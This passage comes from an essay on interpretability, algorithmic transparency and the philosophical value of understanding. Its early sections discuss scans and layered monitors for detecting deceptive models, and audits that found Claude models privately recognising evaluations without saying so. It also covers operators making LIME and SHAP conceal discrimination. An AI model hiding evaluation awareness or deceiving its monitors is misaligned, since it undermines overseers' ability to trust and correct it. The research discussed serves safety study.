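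He is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is deceptive than to show that it isn't. Some arithmetic makes the difference clear. Suppose that a proportion p of models are deceptive, and a scan catches a proportion c of those and never raises a false alarm. After a clean scan, the chance that a model is deceptive is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)]

If one model in ten is deceptive and the scan catches 90% of them with no false alarms, a clean result reduces the chance of deception from 10% to 1.1%. If the scan catches only 10%, the chance is still 9.1%. The scan would have to catch about 99.1% to bring the chance below one in a thousand. With no false alarms, an alarm proves deception however few deceptive models the scan catches. Researchers don't know what share it catches. They can plant aims in models and count how many they find, as Anthropic did, but deception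 that arose by accident might look different.

Nanda recommends using several imperfect defences, since they may not all fail together. If monitoring a model's behaviour catches 90% of misconduct and a probe catches half, and their failures are independent, the two together miss 5%. If everything the monitor misses also gets past the probe, they miss 10%, and the probe adds nothing. So even a weak tool is useful if it fails on different cases from the others. Partial understanding is enough for this purpose, but not to guarantee that a model contains no deception. Nanda doubts that full understanding is near enough to support such a guarantee either, though he allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change this in ways he can't predict.

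### Too complex to explain?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that the ambitious project makes sense even as a long-term aim. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare AI models to the weather and the human mind, complex systems in which countless parts interact weakly. Meteorologists don't forecast by tracking individual molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up each neuron's contribution. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over another. Hendrycks and Hiscott see no reason to assume that a model's reasoning consists of steps a human could grasp.

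Another argument that full understanding is out of reach is based on the size of the models. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers probably wouldn't need such a large model. A summary has to leave something out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the ones where a system does harm.

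This is a strong argument against one short explanation of a whole model, but researchers usually want to answer a particular question. The auditors subtracted a direction that was a tiny fraction of Sonnet 4.5, and that was enough to show that a perfect score was misleading. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, because a developer who asks "Will this model ever attack a real company?" is asking about those cases.

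Hendrycks and Hiscott also review the field's record and conclude that it has achieved almost nothing. One study of BERT, a language model, found that sentences that strongly activated one neuron appeared to share a theme, but the theme disappeared with a different collection of text. Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the parts of the Chinchilla model that handled one kind of task, and those parts did worse when the format of the questions changed slightly. Some methods for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same result after researchers replaced some of the trained network's settings with random numbers.

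*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some methods that test causes can produce plausible explanations of networks that have learned nothing. The title refers to neuroscientists who put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs that it was responding to the people's emotions. The error came from running many statistical tests without correcting for chance. The study is a caution for anyone hoping to build an "MRI for AI", though neuroscientists continued to use MRI. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to state how uncertain their findings are and test them against rival explanations.

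As an alternative, Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend studying patterns of activity spread across many neurons, as a meteorologist studies a storm. The most useful safety tools since then have been closer to this approach than to reverse engineering. The Sonnet 4.5 auditors used one such pattern. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how translating activations into English helped Anthropic audit Claude Opus 4.6. This revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated and didn't say so. These successes are evidence against the verdict that interpretability has achieved almost nothing, but they are consistent with the view that safety can improve without a complete mechanical account.

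Other work in 2026 has encouraged the more ambitious researchers. The company Goodfire argues that individual neurons are much easier to interpret than people thought, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) summarises Goodfire's evidence: it could remove the weakest 92% of neuron activations and raise a model's prediction error by only 2.9%. But testingthewaters asks which texts Goodfire used, and whether the result would hold for nonsense, malicious prompts or patterns that the model had never met. If a dangerous response occurs once in a million passages, an explanation could get it completely wrong and barely change the average error.

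Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons for safety tasks. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had retrained.

### Curiosity as a strategy

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected to how Nanda's team chooses what to study. The team asks how a project would make AI safer, whether it is the right group to do it and whether it could pay off within about ten years. Ngo thinks these questions steer people away from the most important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked it out. Ngo fears that many safety researchers now aim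 only at small reductions in risk and have forgotten that a real science of intelligence is possible. However, he considers pragmatic interpretability more principled than much of what he was criticising.

Some replied that most progress in the world comes from small improvements. Another participant objected that curiosity was also the main driver of AI progress until commercial motives overtook it in recent years, so it helped produce the risks that researchers are now trying to reduce. Ngo answered that the field's early researchers had wanted to understand thinking, and that deep learning took off when people set that goal aside to pursue measurable scores. On his account, these risks came from too little curiosity about how intelligence works. He conceded that it is easy to fit history to a theory afterwards, and that his answer shouldn't fully satisfy anyone.

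Ngo defends pursuing understanding for its own sake, but his reason is instrumental. He argues that researchers should follow their curiosity without a planned use because that is how the most useful discoveries come about. If two laboratories made AI equally safe, one by letting its researchers follow their curiosity and the other by following a plan, Ngo's argument would give no reason to prefer the first. A philosopher who thinks understanding is good in itself could say that the first laboratory had gained something extra. A researcher may simply want to know how a model works, while her employer pays her in the hope that people like her will eventually make models safer.

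A made-up example shows when the employer's hope is reasonable. Suppose a planned project always produces a benefit of 1, while a curiosity-driven project has a 1% chance of producing 200 and otherwise produces nothing. The curiosity-driven project is worth 2 on average, twice as much as the planned one, but an employer who asked researchers to name a likely benefit for each project would reject it because it will probably fail. An employer who funded 100 curiosity-driven projects would have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With ten, the chance would be less than 10%, so a small team has more reason than a whole field to choose work with a predictable benefit.

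We can't learn from Newton and Darwin whether the real chance of success is 1% or one in a million, because we remember them for having succeeded. They also had no deadline. Darwin worked on his theory for about twenty years before publishing it, and a breakthrough that takes that long won't help with the models that companies release next year. Nanda's team accepts that undirected research might produce the greatest breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much of it there should be. They let people explore, but ask them to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that a test can confirm. They do this because they think the field is unlikely to run short of curiosity-driven work, which many researchers already prefer.

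### Why Anthropic's team changed course

On 3 December 2026, Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had also shifted over the past year to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. For years before that, its main aim was to understand models fully, by breaking them into readable components and describing how those work together.

Lindsey emphasizes how much safety work now needs interpretability, whereas Nanda's team had focused on the disappointing returns from ambitious research. Besides monitoring models that write down less of their reasoning, Anthropic has to find the causes of incidents, explain them clearly to the public and anticipate the effects of training. Researchers can name these uses of understanding beforehand, which Ngo thinks isn't possible for the greatest discoveries. But Anthropic can't wait for a complete theory of neural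 networks before explaining an attack.

The team still does basic science, in particular studying how models think and how their training generalises. It now does this at several levels of detail, so it doesn't have to begin with the smallest components. Anthropic's *Research* page still describes the study of models' inner workings as a foundation for safety.

Some of its researchers also continue to work on the older aim. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) hope to read a neural network as people read a computer program. One obstacle is that a network packs many circuits into the same limited space, so two features that never occur together can have a strong connection that does nothing useful or even makes the model worse. If researchers could identify these accidental connections, they might remove them and see the circuits the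 model had really learned. Turner and his colleagues are looking for these connections in a single-layer language model.

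## When does wider understanding of a system do harm?

Good's proof that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff assumes that nobody else reacts to the information. A bank risks little by studying its own scoring model. But if applicants study the model too, some will change the facts it uses to score them, and the bank may start lending to the wrong people. Everyone can end up worse off, even if they all interpret the information correctly.

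### Gaming and improvement

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this as a game between two players. "Jury" publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. "Contestant" reads the rule and may then alter the facts about himself, at a cost. If his real facts are x, he presents whichever version y gives him the highest value of

f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 if the rule accepts y and −1 if it rejects y, and c(x, y) is the cost of turning x into y. Jury wants to judge people by their real facts. Hardt and colleagues give the example of a school that admits children partly by the number of books in their parents' home, which predicts success at school. Once parents know this, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

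Suppose a bank finds that people with more than £2,000 in their account at the end of the month usually repay their loans, and publishes this as its rule. Applicants with less can borrow the difference for a day at a fee of 10%. If getting the loan is worth £50 to each of them, they will pay to add up to £500, so everyone with more than £1,500 now passes. The bank could respond by raising the threshold to £2,500, so that only people who really have more than £2,000 would find it worthwhile to pass. It would then lend to the same people as before it published the rule, but those with less than £2,500 would be up to £50 poorer.

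Hardt and colleagues prove that rules that anticipate gaming can come close to the best possible accuracy for a natural class of costs. The bank's solution works because everyone pays the same fee. An applicant whose mother will lend her £2,000 for a day without a fee passes with little more than £500 of her own, while someone with £2,200 and nobody to borrow from fails.

An applicant could also reach the threshold by spending less for a year. She too would be responding to the rule, but she would probably be a safer borrower. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, count it as gaming only when people make themselves look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure seriously increases this risk only if four conditions hold:

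- The rule relies on a loose stand-in for what the decision-maker really cares about.
- The disclosed information concerns something people can change.
- Changing it is worth the cost.
- The change leaves their real eligibility as it was.

A month-end balance meets all four conditions. Age fails the second, and paying bills on time largely fails the fourth, because someone who pays on time is usually a better borrower. The bank could therefore tell applicants how it counts missed payments without much fear of gaming, and the applicant with the wrongly recorded payment needs that information.

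*Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that people pass a threshold in whatever way takes the least effort, so designers can encourage improvement by making it easier than gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) compared an ordinary rule with one trained to take improvement into account. On all five datasets, a larger share of the people who responded to the rule became better qualified under the second rule than under the first.

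Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, measured how much disclosing an algorithm's rule worsened its predictions in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if an algorithm guessed from this that they were, for example, high earners. Standard algorithms predicted 23% less well on average when participants knew the rule. Algorithms that gave less weight to behaviour that was easy to fake predicted only about 8% less well. This was a hard test for openness, because changing how they used their phones couldn't make participants high earners, so they could earn the reward only by gaming the algorithm.

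Losses can still be large when a lot of money is at stake. Björkegren and colleagues cite Camacho and Conover (2011), who found that after local officials in Colombia learned the formula for deciding who could receive benefits, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

### Does secrecy work?

The American credit-scoring company FICO keeps its exact formula secret to make it harder to game, according to *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020). Security engineers tend to distrust this kind of protection. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures its design, and that only the key, which users can easily change, should be secret. Hardt and colleagues likewise call secrecy about scoring rules "not a robust solution" because a rule may leak and outsiders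 can often work it out from the decisions.

Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't fit machine learning perfectly, because a scoring model has no separate key. An applicant who wants to game the model needs to know the rule itself, which the bank can't replace quickly. Publishing everything therefore gives away more than publishing the design of a good cipher would. But his warning against relying on a secret design still applies strongly, because each decision reveals something about the model. Developers should assume that outsiders will learn the rule, use measures that are hard to fake, and keep secret only details they can change often. A tax authority, for example, could publish what makes a return suspicious and also audit some returns at random. The random selection would work like a key, because people who knew the design still wouldn't know whether they had been selected that year.

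Secrecy can also increase a decision-maker's errors. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who cannot see the current rule and respond to an average of past ones, much as students plan by earlier years' admission cut-offs. These people still manipulate their records, but to suit the past rules instead of the current one. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than it would if it revealed the rule, and the multiple can grow as people give more weight to older rules. This is a mathematical result about worst cases, so it doesn't show that FICO would make fewer mistakes by publishing its formula.

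Decision-makers can also disclose part of a rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) notes that full disclosure is not always the best strategy, and studies systems that disclose only a range within which the rule lies. A bank might say that its minimum balance is somewhere between £2,000 and £3,000. An applicant could still use this range to plan, although she might save more than she needed to.

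### When experts must explain themselves to everyone

Disclosure can also change how decision-makers behave. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't assess. A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact. If she has to justify herself to the public, she may invent a more acceptable reason, a danger the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already pointed out. Nguyen thinks there is a worse danger, that she may stop doing things she can't defend publicly or come to treat the publicly acceptable reasons as her real goals.

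In an example Nguyen takes from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, the US State Department judged other countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions, which anyone can understand. A country that reduced trafficking by reducing poverty would have fewer traffickers to convict, so it would appear to be failing. Similarly, a hospital that had to defend every factor in its diagnostic AI model to the public might drop an informative one because it sounded strange.

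Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes bias and corruption, and sees no painless solution to the dilemma. Cofone and Strandburg worry more about leaving experts unchecked. They regard companies and officials who make important decisions as imperfect agents of the public, who may use secrecy to hide bias or careless work. An outsider can't tell whether an expert who refuses to explain a decision has a subtle reason for it or none. In Houston, the school district dismissed teachers using scores it had never checked, so sparing it from scrutiny would not have protected any expert judgement.

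One compromise is to have other experts do the checking. Nguyen replies that this only moves the problem, because the public must then decide whether to trust the regulators. That is true, but such checking can still help. A bank regulator can follow reasoning that most customers can't, and doesn't profit from the bank's loans.

The public can also judge some experts by their results. Anyone can see whether a bridge stays up, to use Nguyen's example. The public can partly judge lenders this way, since borrowers either repay or don't, although the bank never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It is much harder to see whether a child protection agency made the right decision. Nguyen's argument is most persuasive in fields like this, where outsiders can judge neither the reasons nor the results, but these are also the fields where bad decisions can go unnoticed for longest.

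*Glass Hospitals*, like Nguyen, doubts that transparency should be a general norm in medicine, and recommends that experts interpret information for the particular patients and groups they serve. Metzen, in *Trust in Scientific Expertise and the Varying Demands of Value Transparency*, adds that transparency can mean only disclosing information, making it accessible to the public, or also giving people a way to criticise it, and that each of these can backfire differently.

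### Privacy and trade secrets

Explaining a decision about one person can reveal facts about other people. If a bank justified rejecting a loan application by describing three similar customers who had defaulted, it might expose their finances. The bank can avoid this by showing the applicant only her own file and letting an auditor bound by confidentiality examine everyone's.

Companies also argue that competitors would copy their models. Cofone and Strandburg think this justifies much less secrecy than people usually assume. The relevant purpose of trade secrecy is to let innovators recover what they spend. If a government agency writes its own software, the public has already paid for it, and if the agency commissions a custom system, the price can cover development. The argument for secrecy is stronger when a company develops a product to sell to many customers or to use in its own business.

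Trade secret law usually lets rivals catch up by taking a product apart or inventing it independently. But rivals can't easily take apart a model that runs only on a company's own computers. They may learn enough from its decisions to game it, but not enough to rebuild it. The secret could therefore last much longer than the company needs to recover its investment.

Cofone and Strandburg would require operators to publish how often their systems wrongly accept and wrongly reject people, overall and for different groups. These figures wouldn't reveal the formula or anything else that applicants could exploit. If they showed large disparities, the operator would have to justify them or disclose more. But a bank can't directly count its wrongful rejections, because it doesn't know which rejected applicants would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the bank can still publish what share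 of each group it accepts, and that an operator who can't even estimate its errors has failed a minimum standard. That standard seems demanding for a lender, which may have to lend to some people it would normally reject to get a good estimate.

### Explanations chosen to look fair

An operator can comply with a duty to explain and still mislead people by choosing which explanation to give. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender, Bob, whose model uses income, gender and years worked. He tells a rejected applicant, Alice, that she would have got the loan with a higher income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations that change as few facts as possible, so by his own standard he should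 have told her about gender.

The researchers used a standard dataset to test whether an auditor could catch Bob. When the auditor had the full procedure that Bob claimed to use, checking ten explanations revealed nothing wrong, but checking 100 would have exposed eight that broke his stated rule. An auditor who doesn't know the random settings behind the explanations has a harder task. The researchers searched for explanations with and without allowing changes to sensitive facts such as sex. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted search produced explanations that changed fewer facts on average, so the censored explanations looked better by a common measure of quality.

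Bob could also generate the explanations first and then announce whichever standard made his favourites look best. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures instead of relying on auditors to detect the selection afterwards. A cryptographic commitment like the one Kroll and colleagues describe could stop Bob from changing his standard later, but he could still choose a convenient one at the start.

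Post hoc explanations carry a similar risk. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review of the research, reports that an operator can make LIME and SHAP give reassuring explanations of a model that discriminates. This can mislead even an auditor who can see the model's predictions but relies on the explanations instead of inspecting the model itself. Companies have a motive to do this, since regulation and public opinion reward them for appearing fair (*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, 2025). The experiments on overconfidence suggest that an explanation may also make people less likely to ask further questions.

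### Does understanding models speed up AI?

Researchers who learn how AI models work may also learn how to build more powerful ones, which could worsen the dangers that interpretability research is meant to reduce. *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, 2023) finds no general answer to this problem. It suggests that researchers first show a few trusted people any work that might greatly speed up AI progress, and publish less risky work widely.

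At the time, they knew of very few improvements in AI that had come from studying the insides of particular networks. They warned that this might only mean that interpretability was too primitive to be useful, and thought that better tools would probably help safety and capabilities in proportion. Some researchers worried about H3, a language model design that drew on interpretability work. A contributor to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* replied that, to their knowledge, no advance credited to interpretability had contributed to the most capable models. But *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, which also counts informal analysis as interpretability, credits the close study of attention with "numerous fundamental improvements".

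Hobbhahn and Chan also asked other researchers for their opinions. Nanda favoured publishing and thought that trying to track every indirect effect would paralyse the field. Nate Soares, who is more worried about the effects on capabilities, wanted a large community that shared its findings only among its members. One commenter objected that secrecy would slow the development of practical tools, which improve when thousands of people use and fix them.

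Interpretability has become more useful since then, as Anthropic's audits show. If Hobbhahn and Chan were right that its benefits to safety and capabilities grow together, these successes are also a reason for more caution. But when researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, they learn more about how it behaves than about how to build a stronger model. The case for holding back particular findings is stronger than the case for keeping the whole field secret.

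### Which harms come from understanding itself?

Cofone and Strandburg recommend giving different audiences different information, which would prevent much of this harm. A regulator who understands a bank's model completely doesn't need to game it for a loan or copy it for a rival product. Gaming, privacy and trade secrets are therefore reasons to withhold information from applicants and competitors, but not from regulators. Similarly, the people who repair a system need to understand its security weaknesses before anyone publishes them. Applicants then have to depend on someone else to check what they can't see, so operators should withhold only what would cause harm.

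Alice's case gives no reason to limit understanding, because Bob could mislead her only while she understood too little. Nguyen objects to making experts satisfy people who lack their training. Expert regulators can reduce that problem but not remove it, because the paediatrician may be unable to put her reasons into words even for another doctor.

Faster progress in AI capabilities is the harm that is hardest to avoid by limiting who sees the findings. An AI company's safety researchers need to understand its models, and their colleagues may use the same findings to make the next model more powerful. Keeping the findings inside the company would slow its competitors but not the company itself. Because understanding can do harm here even when it isn't shared widely, researchers have to ask whether a finding is worth seeking at all, as well as who should hear about it.

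## Is understanding worth having for its own sake?

A researcher deciding whether to seek a finding that could speed up dangerous AI will probably weigh its possible harms against its possible uses. But the finding may be worth something even if nobody uses it. Philosophers who study knowledge have long debated whether understanding has this kind of worth, mostly without AI in mind. Their debate goes back to a question in Plato's *Meno*.

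### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates asks why knowledge is better than true opinion, since a traveller who has merely guessed the right road to the city of Larissa will get there just as well as one who knows it. Plato answers that true opinions, like the statues of the mythical sculptor Daedalus, tend to wander off unless something ties them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road that at first seems to go the wrong way. A traveller who knows the road will keep going, while one who guessed may lose confidence. But this advantage is practical, and it disappears if both travellers arrive.

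Linda Zagzebski raises a similar problem for the theory that knowledge is true belief from a reliable source. She points out that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a machine that usually makes good coffee. Likewise, a source's reliability seems to add no value to a belief that is already true. Philosophers call this the swamping problem, because the value of truth swamps the value of reliability.

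In *The Value and Expected Value of Knowledge*, Dutant (2012) argues that people who rank knowledge above true belief are confusing expected value with value itself. To illustrate, suppose that a true belief is worth 1 and a false one 0, and that one diagnostic system is right 90% of the time and another 60%. Before a doctor reads their results, a belief based on the better system has an expected value of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the other. But if both systems correctly diagnose pneumonia in a patient, either belief is worth 1.

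Understanding may face the same problem. In *Understanding and veritism*, Duncan Pritchard discusses the view that truth is the fundamental intellectual good and that understanding gets its intellectual value from its relationship to truth. If an engineer's understanding of a model were good only because it gave her true beliefs about the model's outputs, it would be no more valuable than the beliefs of a colleague who had learned the same outputs from a printed table.

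J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis suspect that the swamping argument proves too much. If reliability adds no value to a true belief, it should add none to a false one either. Good reasoning would then never make any belief better, not even the false belief of a doctor who reasoned carefully from a misleading test. Other philosophers reply to the swamping argument that a true belief might be worth more because of how someone came to hold it, much as Lincoln's pen is valuable because of what he signed with it.

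### Kvanvig's case for understanding

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks that understanding has a value that knowledge lacks. His case against knowledge concerns justified beliefs that are true only by luck. For example, someone might see a rock shaped like a sheep and reasonably conclude that there is a sheep in the field, and be right only because a real sheep is hiding behind the rock. Most philosophers deny that she knows there is a sheep, so they add a condition to the definition of knowledge to exclude this kind of luck. Kvanvig sees nothing valuable in the extra condition. He concludes that justified true belief is as good as knowledge, and that philosophers should study understanding instead.

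Kvanvig defines understanding as having a body of information and grasping the explanatory connections within it, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Value of Knowledge and the Pursuit of Understanding*. He thinks someone can understand a subject even if her beliefs about it are true only by luck. In his example, she reads a book about how the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America. If everything she now believes is true and she sees how it fits together, she understands the subject, even if the book was right by accident. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* explains that Pritchard thinks she doesn't understand it if the book merely repeated rumours that happened to be true, but does if the book was reliable and she was only lucky not to pick up one of the bad ones beside it.

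This dispute affects whether a post hoc explanation can give people understanding. Suppose LIME correctly explains why a bank refused one applicant but wrongly explains many other refusals. On Kvanvig's view, the applicant could still understand the decision, but on Pritchard's she probably couldn't, because her source was unreliable.

Kvanvig explains the value of understanding through curiosity. Curiosity drives people to think, and fitting the pieces of a puzzle together usually satisfies it, so understanding has value for its role in mental life. In *The Value of Understanding*, a survey of the debate, Grimm (2011) wonders whether people want to make sense of the world because it is good to do so, rather than it being good merely because they want it.

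Grimm argues that people want to make sense of the world, not just to feel that they have. A false account can also satisfy curiosity, as the experiments with chatbots' explanations suggest. If satisfied curiosity were all that mattered, a convincing story would give a bank's customers everything of value, even if it were false.

### Is understanding an achievement?

Pritchard claims that achievements, which he defines as successes that come from ability, are valuable for their own sake. He also claims that understanding is always an achievement, although knowledge often isn't. This would explain why, as he puts it, "we would surely rather understand than merely know".

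Pritchard supports the claim about achievements by imagining that you could reach a goal either through your own ability or in some other way, with no practical difference. He thinks you would prefer the achievement, and would be right to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a surgeon with a degenerative disease who forgets which blood vessel to use in a heart bypass and happens to pick a suitable one. The patient does as well as if the surgeon had remembered, but people think less of the success.

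Pritchard stipulates that nothing practical depends on the choice, but this can be hard to keep in mind. People may prefer the skilful operation because a skilled surgeon is more likely to succeed with the next patient. We can remove this consideration by supposing that the surgeon retires the same evening. If people still prefer the skilful operation, they may value achievement for its own sake, or they may simply admire the skill, which the surgeon would have had without operating that day.

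The claim that understanding is always an achievement is more doubtful. Pritchard imagines a man whose house has burned down because of faulty wiring. If he tells his young son, the boy knows why the house burned down but doesn't understand why, because he has no idea how wiring could start a fire. Pritchard concludes that people can pass on knowledge by telling each other things, but that understanding takes work. He requires that an achievement involve a significant obstacle or significant ability, which excludes trivial successes such as picking up a mug.

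Whiting (2012), in *Epistemic Value and Achievement*, replies that understanding can be very easy. A gardener sees slugs on his lettuces and understands at once why they are failing. A father watches his son knock over a glass and understands why there is milk on the floor. If the son comes in from the garden and says that slugs are eating the lettuces, the father understands that too, although the son did all the work. The boy in Pritchard's example lacked background knowledge about wiring, but acquiring it need not have been a feat.

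Pritchard's view would also have an odd consequence for the rejected loan applicant. If her understanding were valuable because it was an achievement, she would get less of that value from a clear letter than from an obscure one that took her a week to work out, and the bank would have a reason, though perhaps a weak one, to write unclearly.

Grimm tries to defend part of Pritchard's argument. When a fire chief tells a homeowner that faulty wiring caused a fire, the chief deserves the credit for the explanation being true, but the homeowner deserves the credit for grasping it. But in the *Meno*, Socrates leads an enslaved boy through a geometric proof so patiently that Socrates seems to deserve most of the credit even for the boy's grasp of it.

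Whiting has a more general objection, which applies even if understanding is always hard to reach. An achievement is something a person does, whereas understanding is a state she is in afterwards. Climbing Everest is a great achievement, but sitting on the summit is not. Similarly, one interpretability researcher may spend a year working out how part of a network operates, and a colleague may learn it from her paper in an afternoon. Only the first has achieved much, but both understand it. Pritchard's argument may explain why her year of work was worthwhile, but it doesn't explain what is good about the state she and her colleague share.

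### Grasping how things depend on one another

Zagzebski looks for the value of understanding in the state itself. She thinks people can know something without knowing that they know it, but that it is "impossible to understand without understanding one understands". If so, understanding protects people against doubt in a way that ordinary knowledge does not.

People often think they understand something when they don't. For centuries, doctors thought they could see how black bile caused melancholy, and many people still think they see how the stars shape their lives. Grimm therefore separates subjective understanding, which is grasping an account that makes sense of one's experience, from objective understanding, which also requires the account to be accurate. A believer in astrology can be sure of having subjective understanding. Grimm thinks people may want even that for its own sake,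 because making sense of things is satisfying.

But two applicants can be equally satisfied when one understands why she was refused and the other has a tidy but false theory about it. Any advantage the first has must then come from objective understanding, not from satisfaction.

Grimm suggests that objective understanding is good because a mind that has it mirrors the world more deeply. A student who accepts on her teacher's word that force equals mass times acceleration has a true belief, but she may not see that doubling the mass while keeping the force the same halves the acceleration. Another student who grasps how the three quantities depend on one another has taken some of the world's structure into her mind. Grimm compares the first student to the Tortoise in a Lewis Carroll story, who agrees to write down every premise and rule of an argument but still fails to see why the conclusion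 follows.

This proposal seems the most promising. It applies no matter how easily someone came to understand, and it distinguishes the engineer who sees how a model's output depends on its inputs from the colleague with the printed table. It also fits the idea that understanding means being able to say what would happen if things were different. Someone who memorised a longer table, including outputs for inputs nobody has tried, would still seem to lack something the engineer has. So the difference doesn't seem to be just that the engineer has more true beliefs, as a sceptic might argue.

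### Feathers and blades of grass

Even if deeper mirroring is good, some things hardly seem worth understanding. Grimm compares understanding why a feather fell one way and not another with knowing that God exists (supposing that this is true). Understanding the feather's fall is surely not more valuable. Pritchard's account has a similar problem, because a person can show real ability in counting the blades of grass on a lawn, or great skill in committing genocide.

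Grimm replies by comparing understanding with knowledge of the same thing. Understanding why the feather fell that way may be better than merely knowing that a draught was responsible, even if neither is worth much. Defenders of achievement give a similar reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They claim only that every achievement has some value as an achievement, which its triviality or wickedness may outweigh. Or they can say that achievements are good by nature even though some are not good, as some people say about pleasure.

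These replies save the principle, but they make it much less useful for deciding what to do. Someone who spends a year counting grass has still wasted a year. The claim that understanding has at least a little value of its own doesn't help a bank decide whether to teach every applicant its scoring formula or hire another clerk to correct its records. That claim is more useful when the subject is deep. Grimm points out that a piece of knowledge may seem profound because it promises to explain many other things. In *understanding understanding*, an interview with Grimm, Marshall reports that Grimm considers understanding how the universe works intrinsically valuable.

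### Do people value it only because it is useful?

Someone who understands how things depend on one another can usually predict and control them better. Grimm sees little reason to doubt that people value understanding for this benefit, but more reason to doubt that they value it for purely intellectual reasons. Some philosophers deny that purely intellectual value exists.

A sceptic could use this to explain away the preference for understanding in imagined cases. A thrifty person may feel uneasy about leaving the lights on in a hotel room, although she won't pay the bill. Similarly, people who have found understanding useful all their lives may keep wanting it even when a philosopher stipulates that it is useless. Dutant's point about expected value could explain this mistake, since understanding may be a good bet in general but add nothing in the case at hand.

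One reply is that usefulness can explain why people came to value something without being their reason for valuing it now. Parents' love helps children survive, but few parents love their children for that reason. This reply shows that the sceptic's explanation is incomplete, but not that understanding is good for its own sake. Defenders of that claim have to rely on judgements about particular cases, such as the wish to know how distant galaxies formed. These judgements are fairly widespread and people still hold them after reflection, which is about as much support as any claim about intrinsic value gets. Richard Ngo defends curiosity for its usefulness, so his argument doesn't support the claim.

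### Is a trained network worth understanding?

Biologists find living cells fascinating whether or not studying them leads to a cure. Neural networks might be interesting in the same way, or they might be accidents of the data their developers happened to collect. Cells also contain accidents of evolution, so being partly accidental doesn't make a network unworthy of study. But what a biologist learns about one cell often holds for many others. If separately trained networks turn out to solve a problem in the same way, understanding one of them will also teach us something about learning or about the problem itself.

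Other facts about a network hold for that network alone. Knowing every accidental connection in Anthropic's tiny language model, for example, would be like knowing why one feather fell where it did. A single bank's scoring formula is closer to this kind of fact than to the workings of a cell. So if the applicant's understanding of the formula matters beyond what it helps her do, the reason is probably her relationship to the decision and not the depth of the subject.

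The philosopher Emily Sullivan separates understanding a model from using it to understand the world. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan (2022) argues that how much scientists can learn from a model is limited mainly by what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is supposed to represent, rather than by the model's complexity or opacity. Her argument bears on scientists' growing use of opaque models to study subjects such as diseases and materials, which seems to trade understanding for better predictions. Jensen (2025), who questions Sullivan's account in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, explains that for Sullivan a model with a weak link shows only how something could come about, as a toy model does.

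Doctors have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the program that classifies photographs of moles might teach them something about the disease even if they can't follow its calculations. There is no such evidence of a link between faces and crime, so a researcher could trace every calculation in the program that rates people's criminality from their faces and still learn nothing about why people commit crimes.

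Someone can also understand a model well and misunderstand the world because of it. A doctor who understood the pneumonia model but didn't know about the intensive care could conclude that asthma protects patients.

If what matters is understanding nature, scientists may sometimes achieve that without understanding the model, and understanding the model may not be enough to achieve it. Understanding the model's workings for their own sake therefore needs a separate defence. That defence is hard to give for a lending formula, but easier for a large language model, which is itself a remarkable part of the world. People who want to know how a machine can produce sensible prose are curious about the machine, and evidence linking it to something else would not answer their question.

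### The mathematicians' declaration

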